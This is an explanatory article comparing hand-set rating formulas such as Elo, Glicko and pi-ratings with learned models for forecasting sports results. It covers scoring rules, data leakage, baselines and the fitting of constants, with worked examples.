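# Expert formulas and machine learning in sports prediction: when can a learned model replace a hand-made one?

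## Formulas, learned models and how forecasts are scored

Sports prediction means estimating, before a game starts, how likely each result is. Bookmakers and bettors do it for money, fans do it for fun, and coaches and analysts use it to find out which parts of play are associated with winning. There are two broad ways to calculate a forecast. A person who knows the sport can write a formula and choose its numbers, or an algorithm can work out the numbers, and sometimes the whole form of the calculation, from past results.

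Take Spain against Morocco on neutral ground, a worked example from Rezaei and Samadi (2026), in *Predicting the 2026 FIFA World Cup with Sufficient Dimension Reduction*. Spain has a rating of 2,123 and Morocco 1,923. These are Elo ratings, after Arpad Elo, who devised the system for chess: each side carries one number, which rises after a good result and falls after a bad one. The Elo formula turns the 200-point gap into an expected score for Spain, counting a win as 1 and a draw as half:

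E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−200/400)) = 0.76

Somebody chose the 400 in that line by hand, along with the 1,500 points every team starts with, the 100 points a side gets for playing at home, and the weights (60 for a World Cup match, 20 for a friendly) that set how much one result moves a rating.

Rezaei and Samadi also forecast the match with a logistic regression, a standard statistical model that turns a weighted sum of inputs into probabilities. Its two inputs are the rating gap and whether the ground is neutral. They chose its six coefficients to make the results of 20,775 past internationals as probable as possible. For this match, the model gives Spain 61.4%, the draw 22.9% and Morocco 15.7%. Counting the draw as half a win, Spain's expected score is 0.73, close to the Elo formula's 0.76. But the regression also gives the draw its own probability, which the Elo formula doesn't. An expected score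 of 0.76 could mean 76% wins and no draws, or 61% wins and 30% draws.

An expert formula, or hand-crafted model, is a forecasting rule with inputs, form and constants chosen by people. In a learned model, an algorithm sets the constants, and often the form, to fit past games. A hybrid is a learned model that takes the output of an expert formula as an input. The regression for Spain and Morocco is a hybrid because its main input is a hand-made rating. Hybrids are common among the strongest systems in soccer.

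The research literature draws these lines in different places. Bunker and Susnjak (2022), in *The Application of Machine Learning Techniques for Predicting Match Results*, reviewed 31 studies and left out any that used only ratings such as Elo, on the ground that ratings are not machine learning. Bunker, Yeung and Fujii (2024), in *Machine Learning for Soccer Match Result Prediction*, describe the usual division into statistical models, machine learning and rating systems, and find it not entirely satisfactory, because so many systems combine them and because logistic regression belongs to statistics and machine learning alike. It is more useful to take a forecasting system apart and ask of each part who or what set it. There are four parts:

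1. The constants. The 100 points for playing at home can be somebody's judgment, or the value that best fits past results.
2. The structure of the rating, meaning which numbers describe a team and how a result changes them. Elo keeps one number per team. Pi-ratings, another hand-made system, keep two, one for home games and one for away games. An algorithm can also learn how to combine a team's recent ratings into a new measure of strength.
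3. The inputs, or features. In early studies, Bunker and Susnjak found, researchers mostly picked these by hand from their knowledge of the sport, and later ones more often let an algorithm do the picking.
4. The rule that turns inputs into a probability. This can be Elo's fixed curve, a fitted regression, or a model of goals. Rezaei and Samadi's goal model expects 1.68 goals for Spain and 0.89 for Morocco, and adding up the scorelines gives 63.1%, 22.6% and 14.3%.

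Real systems mix formulas and learned models. *Football meets machine learning* (Zeileis, 2026) describes a forecast for the 2026 World Cup that uses team strengths estimated from eight years of results, odds from 24 bookmakers, and the ratings and market values of individual players. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, learned from earlier tournaments how to combine these inputs into expected goals. The researchers chose a Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts, to turn expected goals into the chance of each scoreline.

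### Scoring a forecast

Accuracy, the simplest score, is the share of games in which the outcome given the highest probability happened. Nearly all the studies in Bunker and Susnjak's review used it, but it ignores how high that probability was. Suppose the favourite wins six of ten tennis matches, and one forecaster gave the favourite a 60% chance every time while another gave 90%. Both have an accuracy of 60%, but anyone who bet using the second forecaster's probabilities would have lost a lot of money.

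Log loss separates the two forecasters. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual result, averaged over the games, and lower is better. The cautious forecaster scores 0.67 and the bold one 0.98. Giving each player 50% every time, which requires no knowledge of tennis, would have scored 0.69, better than the bold forecaster.

Real forecasts can also have the same accuracy but different log losses, though the difference is less dramatic. Ding, Guo and Xu (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, had four AI assistants forecast all 104 matches of the tournament, about a day before each kickoff. ChatGPT and Grok picked the same favourite in every match, so their accuracy had to be identical, at 68.3%, but their log losses were 0.814 and 0.803. That gap is too small for one tournament to establish that Grok's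 probabilities are better.

Soccer results also have an order, since a draw lies between a home win and an away win. The ranked probability score (RPS) takes account of this by comparing running totals:

RPS = ½ [(p_H − a_H)² + (p_H + p_D − a_H − a_D)²]

Here p_H and p_D are the probabilities of a home win and a draw, and each a is 1 if that outcome happened and 0 if it didn't. Take a forecast of 0.5 for the home win, 0.3 for the draw and 0.2 for the away win. The running totals are 0.5 and 0.8. If the home side wins, they should have been 1 and 1, so the misses are 0.5 and 0.2, and the score is (0.25 + 0.04)/2 = 0.145. Lower is better here too. The same forecast scores as follows for each possible result:

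| Result | Probability given | Log loss | RPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home win | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.145 |
| Draw | 0.3 | 1.204 | 0.145 |
| Away win | 0.2 | 1.609 | 0.445 |

In the middle row, the RPS for a draw is the same as for a home win, even though the forecast gave the draw a much lower probability. This happens because a draw is the middle outcome, so no probability is more than one step away from it.

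People disagree about whether the RPS is a good way to score soccer forecasts. Dubitzky, Lopes and colleagues (2018), in *The Open International Soccer Database for machine learning*, chose it for a forecasting contest and defended it with an example. Suppose the home side wins, and two forecasts had given the home win, draw and away win probabilities of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). Log loss gives both forecasts the same score, and so does the Brier score, which adds up the squared gap between each probability and what happened. Dubitzky and colleagues think the first forecast was clearly better because it put more on the draw, and the RPS gives it the better (lower) score, 0.085 against 0.125.

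Wheatcroft (2019), in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches*, rejects this kind of argument because one result can't show which forecast was better. If the true chances that day were 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, then the forecast with less on the draw was perfect, whoever won. A score should instead be proper, meaning that forecasters get the best score on average by stating the true chances. Log loss, Brier and RPS are all proper, so Wheatcroft compared how many simulated matches each needed to distinguish a perfect set of forecasts from a rival set. Log loss needed fewer than the other two.

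That seems the better argument, and it favours log loss. But the RPS is so well established in soccer that anyone comparing a model with earlier work needs it. Reporting both is easy, and *A market-initialised accelerated failure time model for in-play football forecasting* (2026) does so. Two proper scores can rank a pair of imperfect models differently, so a narrow win on one of them is weak evidence that a model is better.

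A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the events given a 70% chance happen. Calibration is measured by sorting forecasts into bins by stated probability and comparing the probabilities in each bin with how often the events happened. In the World Cup test, Gemini had the smallest average gap between the two on its favourites, 0.068 against 0.097 to 0.116 for the other three assistants, but the worst log loss of the four. A forecaster can easily be well calibrated without knowing anything about the teams, by giving every home side the long-run frequency of home wins.

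### Keeping the future out of the test

A model nearly always fits the games it learned from better than it fits new ones, because some patterns in any set of results are due to chance and won't recur. Fitting these chance patterns is called overfitting. The remedy is an out-of-sample test, which uses games played after the ones the model was fitted to. To test their models on the 2018 World Cup, Rezaei and Samadi fitted them only to games played before the opening match on 14 June. Dubitzky and colleagues went further by running a contest in which entrants had to submit forecasts for 206 matches by midnight on 30 March 2017, before any of the matches had been played.

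Much of machine learning uses a different test, cross-validation. The researcher shuffles the data, splits it into, say, ten parts, and tests on each part a model trained on the other nine. This works when the cases have no order. With matches, it lets a model train on results from May to predict those from March, and a team's results in May are good evidence of how strong it was in March. Bunker and Susnjak found this mistake in several of the studies they reviewed. Bunker and colleagues suggest a way to spot it. Most studies that predict wins, draws and losses in soccer report accuracies between 45% and 55%, so a figure above 80% should raise suspicion. They cite one study that used shuffled cross-validation and reported 99.56%. Shuffling alone is unlikely to explain that figure, and the inputs probably revealed the results as well.

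*Model validation in machine learning* (2026) defines leakage as giving a model information that would be unavailable at the moment of prediction. Early versions of the model in *Cycling Race Time Prediction* (2026) used the rider's speed of ascent, which nobody knows until the ride is over. They explained more than 97% of the variation in ride times but failed on future rides. A version that used only the route and the rider's fitness explained 92.2% and was usable. Soccer forecasters face the same problem with shots, passes and cards, which they can use only as averages over earlier matches. Ratings can also leak if the data set contains their post-match values.

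*Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (Sharma, 2026) measured how much leakage inflates a model's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The study ran 600 paired comparisons on eight data sets, none of them about sport, and did not test for leaks across time. Leaks that exposed the test answers, or put copies of test cases into the training data, added 1.5 to 2.4 percentage points on average. Rival sports models often differ by less than that. Using test cases only to rescale inputs or fill in missing values made no clear difference. When Sharma replaced a meaningless category with the average outcome of its members, test cases included, AUC rose by 5.87 points with two cases per category and by 0.61 with fifty. A team's win rate over a whole season, including the game to be forecast, is the same sort of input, and it will mislead most for teams with few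 games.

One of Rezaei and Samadi's results needs this kind of caution. Seven of their models, including gradient-boosted trees, have an RPS between 0.209 and 0.219 over two World Cups. Four others, which use six months of rating history instead of only the current rating, score about 0.13. Rezaei and Samadi state that every input predates its match. But a leak of later data into the inputs would produce the same kind of drop, so someone should check the dates of the monthly ratings before counting it as a gain.

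### Baselines and luck

A forecaster's score means little unless it is compared with the score of a forecaster who knows nothing about the teams. In the 216,743 league matches that Dubitzky and colleagues collected, the home side won 45.42%, 27.11% were draws and the away side won 27.47%. A naive baseline forecasts those three percentages for every match. It therefore always picks the home side, which gave it an accuracy of 45.15% and an RPS of 0.2261 on the 206 contest matches. Using each league's own percentages improved the RPS only to 0.2255, and several entrants did worse than that.

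So an accuracy of 52% in soccer is about seven points better than an uninformed guess, even though it looks like a coin toss. The baseline also varies between competitions, which makes raw accuracies hard to compare. Bunker and Susnjak report 93% for a study of the 2003 Rugby World Cup, where a few strong nations met many weak ones, and 46% for a study of a national rugby league with more even teams. These figures don't mean that the first model was twice as good. The plain rating formula that a learned model is meant to replace is a harder baseline, and bookmakers' odds are harder still.

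Luck also affects measured accuracy. If a model's true accuracy is about 52%, its accuracy on 206 matches has a standard error of √(0.52 × 0.48 / 206), or about 3.5 percentage points, which gives a 95% range of roughly 45% to 59%. The rule "always pick the home side" scored at the bottom of that range.

Comparing two models on the same matches reduces the noise somewhat, because they share most of the luck. Only the games that one model got right and the other got wrong affect the difference in accuracy. With 20 such games out of 206, the difference between two equally good models has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, so a lead of one or two points could easily be chance. At the World Cup, the best of the four AI assistants predicted only three more matches correctly than the worst.

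Log loss and RPS also have sampling noise. The usual way to estimate it is to resample matches from the test set thousands of times, with repeats allowed, and recompute the score each time. *A market-initialised accelerated failure time model for in-play football forecasting* uses 10,000 resamples, and it resamples whole matches because forecasts from different minutes of one match are not independent. Only more matches can reduce the noise. For an accuracy near 52%, a standard error of one percentage point requires about 2,500 matches, more than six seasons of the English Premier League.

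## How a hand-set rating formula predicts a game

An Elo system does two calculations for each game. Before the game it turns the two ratings into a forecast, and afterwards it uses the result to correct the ratings. The forecast is the first player's expected score, E, as in the example of Spain and Morocco. It depends only on d, the first player's rating minus the second's:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

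If a player rated 1600 meets one rated 1500, d is 100 and E is 1/(1 + 10^(−0.25)) = 0.64, which leaves 0.36 for the opponent. After the game, the first player's rating changes by

K(S − E)

where S is the actual score (1, 0.5 or 0). K, the K-factor, sets how far one result moves a rating. The opponent's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. With K = 32, the possible results have these effects:

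| Result for the favourite | S − E | Favourite's new rating | Opponent's new rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win | +0.36 | 1611.5 | 1488.5 |
| Draw | −0.14 | 1595.5 | 1504.5 |
| Loss | −0.64 | 1579.5 | 1520.5 |

The favourite gains about 11.5 points for a win and loses about 20.5 for a defeat. If its expected score of 0.64 is accurate, the gains and losses cancel out over many games. If the favourite does better than that, the gains outweigh the losses and its rating rises until the expected score matches the results.

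The 400 in the formula means that a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score ten times as many game points, or about 91% of the total, as the chess site Lichess explains. Like the 400, the base of 10 and the usual K-factors of 16 and 32 are conventions, as Holý and Černý note in *Score-Driven Rating System for Sports* (2026). Some of these choices don't affect the forecasts. For example, FIFA, soccer's governing body, uses 600 where chess uses 400, but multiplying every chess rating and K by 1.5 would give the same forecasts with 600. The size of K relative to the scale does affect the forecasts, as do the terms that experts add for a particular sport.

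### What experts add

Plain Elo needs only the players' names and the result. Most versions in use add something, and each addition is based on a belief about the sport.

| Addition | Change to the formula | Belief behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Home advantage | Add a fixed bonus, often 100 points, to the home side's rating before calculating E | Playing at home helps every team about equally |
| Margin of victory | Multiply K by a number that grows with the margin | A 4–0 win is better evidence of strength than a 1–0 win |
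| Court surface | Keep separate tennis ratings for clay, grass and hard courts | Some players are much stronger on one surface than on another |
| Importance | Use a larger K for big events | Teams try hardest when most is at stake |
| Inactivity | Move a rating towards the average after a long break | Old results are a poor guide to current form |
| Uncertainty | Give each player a separate K | A newcomer's tenth game is more informative than a veteran's thousandth |

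On the usual scale, the 100-point home bonus raises the expected score of an evenly matched home side from 0.50 to 0.64. For a home side already 400 points ahead, it raises the expected score only from 0.91 to 0.95. Szczecinski (2026), in *New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians*, notes that the same kind of bonus can represent the advantage of the white pieces in chess.

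A tutorial from the software company Oracle multiplies K by a factor that depends on the margin of victory. The factor is 1 for a one-goal win, 1.5 for two goals and 1.75 for three, and it rises by 0.125 for each further goal, so a 7–0 win counts 2.25 times as much as a 1–0 win. According to the tutorial, the increments are small because the last goals of a rout usually reflect squad depth.

Researchers disagree about whether a rating should count the margin of victory. The statistician David Harville argued in 1977 that an American football team should get credit for winning but not for running up the score. Constantinou and Fenton (2013), in *Determining the level of ability of football teams by dynamic ratings*, reject this for soccer and cite work by John Goddard in which past goals were somewhat more useful for forecasting than past results. They disagree partly because Harville is asking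 what a team deserves, while Constantinou and Fenton want to predict how it will do next week.

Governing bodies have to consider which teams and players are most deserving, because they compete for places in the rankings. FIFA's formula has no term for home advantage. Holý and Černý think that such a term makes a rating less fair. They also call it "unsportsmanlike" to pull ratings back towards a fixed level, because this assumes that a player's future is already settled. Forecasters don't have to consider fairness. Silver Bulletin's *How we calculate our PELE ratings* describes an expert-built Elo system used to forecast the 2026 World Cup. Its designers included whatever helped to predict results and ignored which teams were most deserving.

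For years FIDE, the international chess federation, treated any rating difference above 400 points as exactly 400. This hand-set rule capped a grandmaster's expected score at 0.92, so with the grandmaster's K of 10, a win over anybody was worth at least 0.8 points, as ChessBase's *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule* explains. In two months of 2025 Hikaru Nakamura, ranked second in the world, gained nine points by winning 11 games out of 11 against players rated 2250 or lower, according to ChessBase's *FIDE changes rating regulations* (2025). FIDE then removed the cap from 1 October 2025 for players rated 2650 or higher, about 70 people. *FIDE Faces Backlash After Rule Changes, Accused Of ‘Stealing’ Rating Points* lists this as the fourth wording of the rule since 2021. A 2650 player now gains nothing for beating a 1900 player, because FIDE sets the expected score at 100%, while the Elo formula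 gives 98.7%. Records of past games could show which expected score is most accurate, but FIDE justified the change mainly as a matter of fairness at the top.

FIFA gives each match a weight based on its importance: 5 or 10 for a friendly, 25 for a World Cup qualifier, and 60 for a World Cup match from the quarter-finals on. If a team rated 1300 beats one rated 1500, it gains 17 points in a qualifier and 41 in a World Cup quarter-final. Because friendlies have such low weights, the rating of a team that plays little else hardly changes.

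After a long break, a rating may be wrong, but nobody knows in which direction. Moving it towards the average is a crude remedy. Glicko, which the statistician Mark Glickman introduced in 1995, gives each player a second number, the rating deviation (RD), which works like a standard error for the rating. It grows while the player is inactive and shrinks with each game. For a single game, the change in rating is

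[q·g / (1/RD² + q²g²E(1 − E))] × (S − E)

Here q is ln(10)/400, or 0.00576, and g is 1/√(1 + 3q²R²/π²), where R is the opponent's rating deviation. Glicko also multiplies the rating lead by g when it calculates E, so the forecast moves towards 50% if the opponent's rating is uncertain.

The part in square brackets replaces K. Suppose again that a player rated 1600 beats one rated 1500, whose rating deviation is 50. If the winner's deviation is also 50, the effective K is 14 and the winner gains 5 points. If the winner is a newcomer with Glicko's starting deviation of 350, the effective K is 364 and the winner gains 132 points. A later version, Glicko-2, also tracks how erratic each player's results are. Stephenson (2026), in *Rating Australian Rules Football Teams With The PlayerRatings Package*, calls such systems "fast and surprisingly accurate".

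### Pi-ratings, a second design

Elo's use of one rating per team and the same home bonus for every team is also a design choice. For soccer, Constantinou and Fenton instead gave each team separate home and away ratings, called pi-ratings. Both start at 0, the level of an average team, and change based on goal differences rather than wins.

*Dolores* (Constantinou, 2018) uses Leicester City's 2–0 home win over Stoke City on 1 April 2017 as a worked example. The prediction uses only Leicester's home rating, 0.463, and Stoke's away rating, 0.038.

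1. Turn each rating R into an expected goal difference against an average team, 10^(|R|/3) − 1, with a minus sign if R is negative. This gives 0.427 for Leicester and 0.029 for Stoke, so Leicester should win by 0.397 goals.
2. Find the error e. Leicester won by 2, so e is 1.603.
3. Damp the error with 3 log₁₀(1 + e), which gives 1.246.
4. Multiply by a learning rate, λ = 0.054, to get 0.067. Leicester's home rating rises to 0.530 and Stoke's away rating falls to −0.029.
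5. Pass on a share of the change, γ = 0.79, to each team's other rating. Leicester's away rating rises from 0.209 to 0.262, and Stoke's home rating falls from 0.538 to 0.485.

Step 3 dampens large errors on the assumption that winning matters more than scoring extra goals, so an error of four goals counts only 2.3 times as much as an error of one.

A team's ratings can fall after a win if it wins by less than the formula predicted. In an example from Constantinou and Fenton, a home side with a home rating of 1.6 meets a visitor with an away rating of −1.2. The formula predicts a home win by about 3.9 goals, so the home side's ratings fall if it wins 4–1. In an Elo system with a margin multiplier, the winner's rating always rises, because the margin changes only the size of the update.

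Separate home and away ratings also allow home advantage to differ between teams. Constantinou and Fenton found that, between 2007 and 2012, Manchester United and Blackburn each had a large gap between their home and away ratings, while Arsenal and Wolves had almost none. Giving every club the same home bonus of 100 points would have been wrong for some of them.

Pi-ratings also involve arbitrary choices. Constantinou and Fenton admit that many other damping curves are possible and consider their fixed choice a weakness. The update also doesn't account for the time between matches, so last week's match and the last match before the summer break count equally.

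Constantinou converted the ratings into probabilities by sorting nearly 150,000 past matches into 42 bands of rating difference and learning how matches in each band ended. For Leicester against Stoke, after a tiny adjustment for form, this gave 48.6% for the home win, 26.1% for the draw and 25.3% for the away win. The bookmakers' average was 47.0%, 27.9% and 25.1%. The system therefore combines a hand-designed rating with a learned last step.

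Constantinou and Fenton compared pi-ratings with two versions of Elo by simulating £1 bets over five Premier League seasons. The 1,887 bets based on pi-ratings made a profit of £57.62, and both Elo versions did considerably worse. But at the average odds and success rate of those bets, luck alone would give the total a standard error of about £64, so the profit is weak evidence of an edge over the bookmakers. The simulation also assumed that the bettor always got the best odds on the market.

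### Elo is already a learning algorithm

Elo's curve is the same as that of a standard statistical model of wins and losses, the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each player i a strength θᵢ, and the probability that i beats j is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − θⱼ)))

Only the units differ from Elo's: one unit of θ is 400/ln(10), or about 174 rating points.

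Now suppose that the strengths are unknown and someone wants to learn them from results by making the log loss small. For one game between i and j, the log loss is −S ln p − (1 − S) ln(1 − p), and its slope with respect to θᵢ works out to p − S. Gradient descent, the method behind most training of neural networks, moves each unknown number a small step in the direction that reduces the loss:

θᵢ ← θᵢ + η(S − p)

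This is the Elo update. The learning rate η is K in different units, so K = 32 corresponds to η = 32/174, or about 0.18. If the favourite wins in the example of 1600 against 1500, its expected score for a rematch rises from 0.64 to 0.67, and the log loss for another win falls from 0.446 to 0.400.

Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, describe Elo as online gradient descent, where "online" means that it uses each game once, in order. One of their data sets covers about 185,000 chess players. An Elo system learns a rating for each of them from results, while people choose only the form of the calculation and a handful of constants.

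The rating update matches gradient descent exactly only for the logistic curve, as Szczecinski proves and as do Holý and Černý. Elo first used the normal curve, but the logistic replaced it because it was easier to compute. With a normal curve, a gradient step would also multiply S − E by a factor that depends on the rating lead. Szczecinski thinks omitting this factor matters little in practice because learning from one game at a time is already approximate.

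K can be treated as a learning rate. A larger K lets a rating reach a player's real strength sooner but makes the rating fluctuate more afterwards. Szczecinski simulated 30 players of constant strength on the chess scale. With an average K of 20, their ratings took roughly 70 to 104 games per player to settle, and then varied with a standard deviation of about 42 points. With K = 60, they settled about three times as fast, but the standard deviation was 76 points.

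Even with a small K, ratings are noisy. By Szczecinski's rule of thumb, with a K of 10, a player needs a lead of about 42 points to have an 84% chance of really being the stronger player. In March 2026, each gap between neighbours in FIDE's top 20 was under 20 points.

National soccer teams have the opposite problem, because they play too few games for their ratings to adjust quickly. FIFA adopted its Elo formula in 2018. A team playing only friendlies with K = 10 would need about 104 matches to close 63% of the gap between its starting rating and its proper level. Szczecinski calculated the equivalent number for each team's own mix of matches and found that 80% of teams had played fewer than that by July 2024, so their ratings still depended heavily on the starting ratings FIFA gave them. Fitting K to past results instead of choosing it by hand does not remove the tradeoff, because a larger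 K makes ratings adjust faster but also makes them noisier.

### What the formula cannot express

An Elo formula adds its terms together, so each is worth the same number of points regardless of the others. Suppose an expert gives the home side 100 points and takes 30 from any team with little rest. The formula then subtracts 30 points for short rest at any altitude, although tired visitors may well suffer more in thin air. The expert can add a term for that combination, but has to think of it first and then choose its size.

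Rating leads add up. If A scores 75% against B, and B scores 75% against C, each lead is 191 points, so A leads C by 382 and the formula predicts that A will score 90% against C. But in some games, differences in playing style can create cycles that no set of single ratings can reproduce. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 70% of the time. If the three pairs meet equally often, the formula predicts best by rating all three players equally and forecasting 50% for every game. Its average log loss is then 0.693, against 0.611 for the true chances. Models with several numbers per player can represent cycles, but they need more games to learn those numbers.

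The missing draw probability is a more practical problem. In *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm*, Szczecinski and Djebbi (2019) derived a win-draw-loss model for which the Elo update is a gradient step even with draws. The model gives a win probability E², a draw probability 2E(1 − E), and a loss probability (1 − E)². These are the probabilities we would get if each game had two independent hidden rounds, the player won each round with probability E, and the game was a draw when each side won one. For two equal teams, the model gives a 50% chance of a draw, but only about 25% of matches in ten seasons of the English Premier League were draws.

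Szczecinski and Djebbi fix this with a model that Roger Davidson published in 1970. With u = 10^(d/800), the probabilities are

win = u / (u + 1/u + κ), draw = κ / (u + 1/u + κ)

and the remainder is the chance of a loss. The draw parameter κ can match the sport. Setting it to 0 gives the Bradley-Terry model, 2 gives the 50% draws that Elo implies, and about 0.7 fits the Premier League.

Szczecinski and Djebbi still recommend κ = 1, partly because they find it odd for a draw between equal teams to be less likely than a win for either team. Their results don't support this intuition. Averaged over the second halves of the ten seasons, the log loss was 0.973 with κ = 0.7 and 0.983 with κ = 1. Most of the difference came from seasons with few draws.

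In Davidson's model, the rating gap between two players depends only on the ratio of their wins, a questionable feature that the statistician H. A. David pointed out and *Tied Pools and Drawn Games* (2025) discusses. If A wins 2% of the games against B, loses 1% and draws the rest, the model gives them the same rating gap as two players who never draw, one winning 67% of their games and the other 33%. Most chess players would consider the first pair almost equal.

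Even a rough draw parameter works much better than the one implied by Elo. Szczecinski tested this on FIFA's published ratings and the international matches played between November 2022 and July 2024. Forecasts using Elo's implied draw model had a log loss of 0.998, not far below the 1.099 from giving a win, draw and loss equal probability. Setting the draw parameter from the share of draws in earlier matches, and rescaling the rating gaps to suit, reduced the log loss to 0.904 without changing the ratings.

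## Fitting a formula's constants to past results

The smallest step from an expert formula to a learned model is to keep the formula and fit its constants to past results. The draw parameter and K can both be fitted this way. Choosing K involves a tradeoff that nobody can settle from knowledge of the sport alone.

Suppose a chess player rated 1500 has a true strength of 1700 and plays opponents accurately rated 1500. The formula predicts an average score of 0.50 per game, but the player actually averages 0.76, so the first game raises the player's rating by 0.26 × K points on average. The last two columns below use approximations from Szczecinski.

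| K | Average gain in the first game | Games needed to close 63% of the gap | Standard deviation once settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.6 points | 70 | 29 points |
| 40 | 10.4 points | 17 | 59 points |

With the larger K, a rating reaches the player's level four times as fast but is then twice as noisy. The best K depends on how quickly players' real strengths change and how often they play, so it differs from one game to another.

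Noise in the ratings also changes the best value for the 400 in the formula. Part of any lead in noisy ratings is luck, so a forecast that treats the whole lead as skill will be too confident. In Szczecinski's simulation of 30 players, the best scale for forecasting was 1.13 times the nominal one with K = 20 and 1.45 times with K = 60. The chess statistician Jeff Sonas found a factor of about 1.25 in 2011, which raises the 400 to 500 and lowers the expected score for a 200-point lead from 0.76 to 0.72.

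### Trying many settings

Maitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical parameterization of the Elo Rating System*, describe a simple way to tune K:

1. Choose a setting and run through all the games in order, updating the ratings.
2. Fit a logistic regression that forecasts the winner of each game from the rating difference before it.
3. Score the forecasts, repeat for every other setting, and keep the best one.

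They tried this on 4.64 million two-player games of Ludo, a dice board game, which 320,978 people played online over two and a half months in 2024. Each player's K could drop twice as the player gained experience. They tried 12 settings, each consisting of three values of K and the two game counts at which K dropped.

The choice of K hardly affected the F1 score, which ranged only from 0.548 to 0.554. F1 combines the share of predicted wins that happened with the share of actual wins that the model predicted. Several settings practically tied for first place, so Maitra and colleagues picked one at random, with K = 60 for the first five games, 30 for the next five and 16 after that. Halving all three values gave the same F1.

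F1 is also a coarse measure for fitting constants because, like accuracy, it ignores how high the probabilities were. Still, a wide range of sensible K values probably works about equally well in Ludo, where a player with a lead of under 30 points won only 52% of the time.

The regression's slope was 0.0046 per rating point, while Elo's 400 corresponds to 0.0058, so the scale that fits the Ludo data is about 500, close to what Sonas found in chess. In a second data set of 184,000 games between seven bots, the scale was about 411. The lower scale fits Szczecinski's explanation, because noise matters less when the real differences in strength are large, and the bots' games were much easier to predict.

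Nguyen and Tran (2026) tuned more constants at once in *An Adaptive Glicko-2 Rating Framework for Probabilistic Football Forecasting and Season Simulation*. They started from Glicko-2 and added a home bonus, an adjustment for the margin of victory, and a weight for how far the winner had dominated the match. They also let a team's rating and its uncertainty jump between seasons and after transfer windows. They used 3,040 English Premier League matches and held out the last three seasons for testing.

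The tuned system reduced the Brier score for the ratings from 0.1654 to 0.1587, or 4%. The home bonus alone reduced it by 2.6%, the margin of victory by 0.7%, and a term for recent form by about 0.005%. The gain was much smaller for forecasts of win, draw and loss. Their log loss fell from 0.998 to 0.993 over 1,140 matches, and some of that could be luck. The home bonus alone didn't change the log loss, presumably because the step that turned ratings into three probabilities already accounted for home advantage.

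Holý and Černý give a method for deriving new rating formulas. The designer writes down the probability of every possible result, given the current ratings, and uses the slope of its logarithm to update the ratings. For wins and losses this gives Elo, and the same method works for goal differences or the finishing order of a race. They prove that if one player's rating is too high and all the others are right, the next update will lower it on average. They don't test any forecasts, so they don't show that the method improves accuracy. The designer also still has to fit K and the scale.

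### The Poisson model of goals

In one long-established soccer model, experts chose the form and the data set every constant. Michael Maher published it in 1982. Each team i has an attacking strength aᵢ and a defensive weakness dᵢ, and there is one home factor h. If team i plays at home against team j, the expected goals are

home: λ = h · aᵢ · dⱼ, away: μ = aⱼ · dᵢ

The chance that the home side scores exactly k goals is then λᵏe^(−λ)/k!, the Poisson distribution, and the away side's goals follow the same rule with μ. A league of 20 teams has 41 constants, one of which is redundant because doubling every attack and halving every defence leaves λ and μ unchanged. An algorithm picks the values that make the actual scores of past matches most probable. People chose the Poisson distribution, the multiplication and the assumption that the two sides score independently. The soccer ratings of Daniel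 Berrar and colleagues, covered below with the forecasting contests, also combine a hand-made formula with fitted constants.

Take a match with 1.5 expected goals for the home side and 1.0 for the visitors. The chance of a 1–0 home win is 0.335 × 0.368, or 12.3%. Other scores work the same way:

| Home goals | Away 0 | Away 1 | Away 2 | Away 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.2% | 8.2% | 4.1% | 1.4% |
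| 1 | 12.3% | 12.3% | 6.2% | 2.1% |
| 2 | 9.2% | 9.2% | 4.6% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 4.6% | 4.6% | 2.3% | 0.8% |

The probabilities on the diagonal, continued to higher scores, add up to a 26.0% chance of a draw. Those below the diagonal add up to a 48.8% chance of a home win, and those above it to a 25.2% chance of an away win.

In 1997 Mark Dixon and Stuart Coles relaxed the assumption that the two teams' goals are independent, which fits badly at low scores. They added a constant ρ that changes only four cells of the table. They multiplied the chance of 0–0 by 1 − λμρ, of 1–0 by 1 + μρ, of 0–1 by 1 + λρ and of 1–1 by 1 − ρ. With ρ = −0.1, 0–0 and 1–1 each gain 1.2 percentage points in this example, and 1–0 and 0–1 each lose 1.2. The forecast becomes 47.6% for the home win, 28.4% for the draw and 24.0% for the away win. Dixon and Coles also gave older matches less weight, and chose the rate of decay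 that gave the best forecasts of matches not yet used to fit the model.

### Elo against the rest of the world

In 2010 Sonas held a public contest on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions, to find out whether anyone could forecast chess results better than Elo. *How I won the "Chess Ratings — Elo vs the Rest of the World" Competition* (Sismanis, 2010) describes the design. The data covered about 73,000 games between roughly 8,000 anonymous players, or about 18 games per player. Entrants saw the results of the first 100 months and had to forecast about 8,000 games from the last five. A public leaderboard showed their scores on a fifth of those games, and their scores on the rest decided the winner.

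Sonas entered plain Elo as a benchmark. It led for a few hours, and a week later it was 14th of 80 submissions, according to The Week in Chess' *Elo vs The Rest of the World (Rating System Competition)*.

Sismanis won with Elo++, which is close to the original. It has one rating per player, the usual logistic curve and a bonus for the white pieces. But where Elo updates its ratings once after each game, Elo++ goes over the whole history about 50 times, looking for the ratings that minimise

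Σ w (E − S)² + λ Σ (rᵢ − aᵢ)²

The first sum runs over games and measures how badly the ratings fit the results. The weight w is (month/100)², so a game from month 50 counts a quarter as much as one from month 100. The second sum runs over players and penalises any rating rᵢ that is far from aᵢ, the average rating of that player's opponents, with recent opponents counting most. Sismanis added this penalty because chess players mostly enter tournaments with people of similar strength, so opponents' ratings are good evidence of strength when a player has few games.

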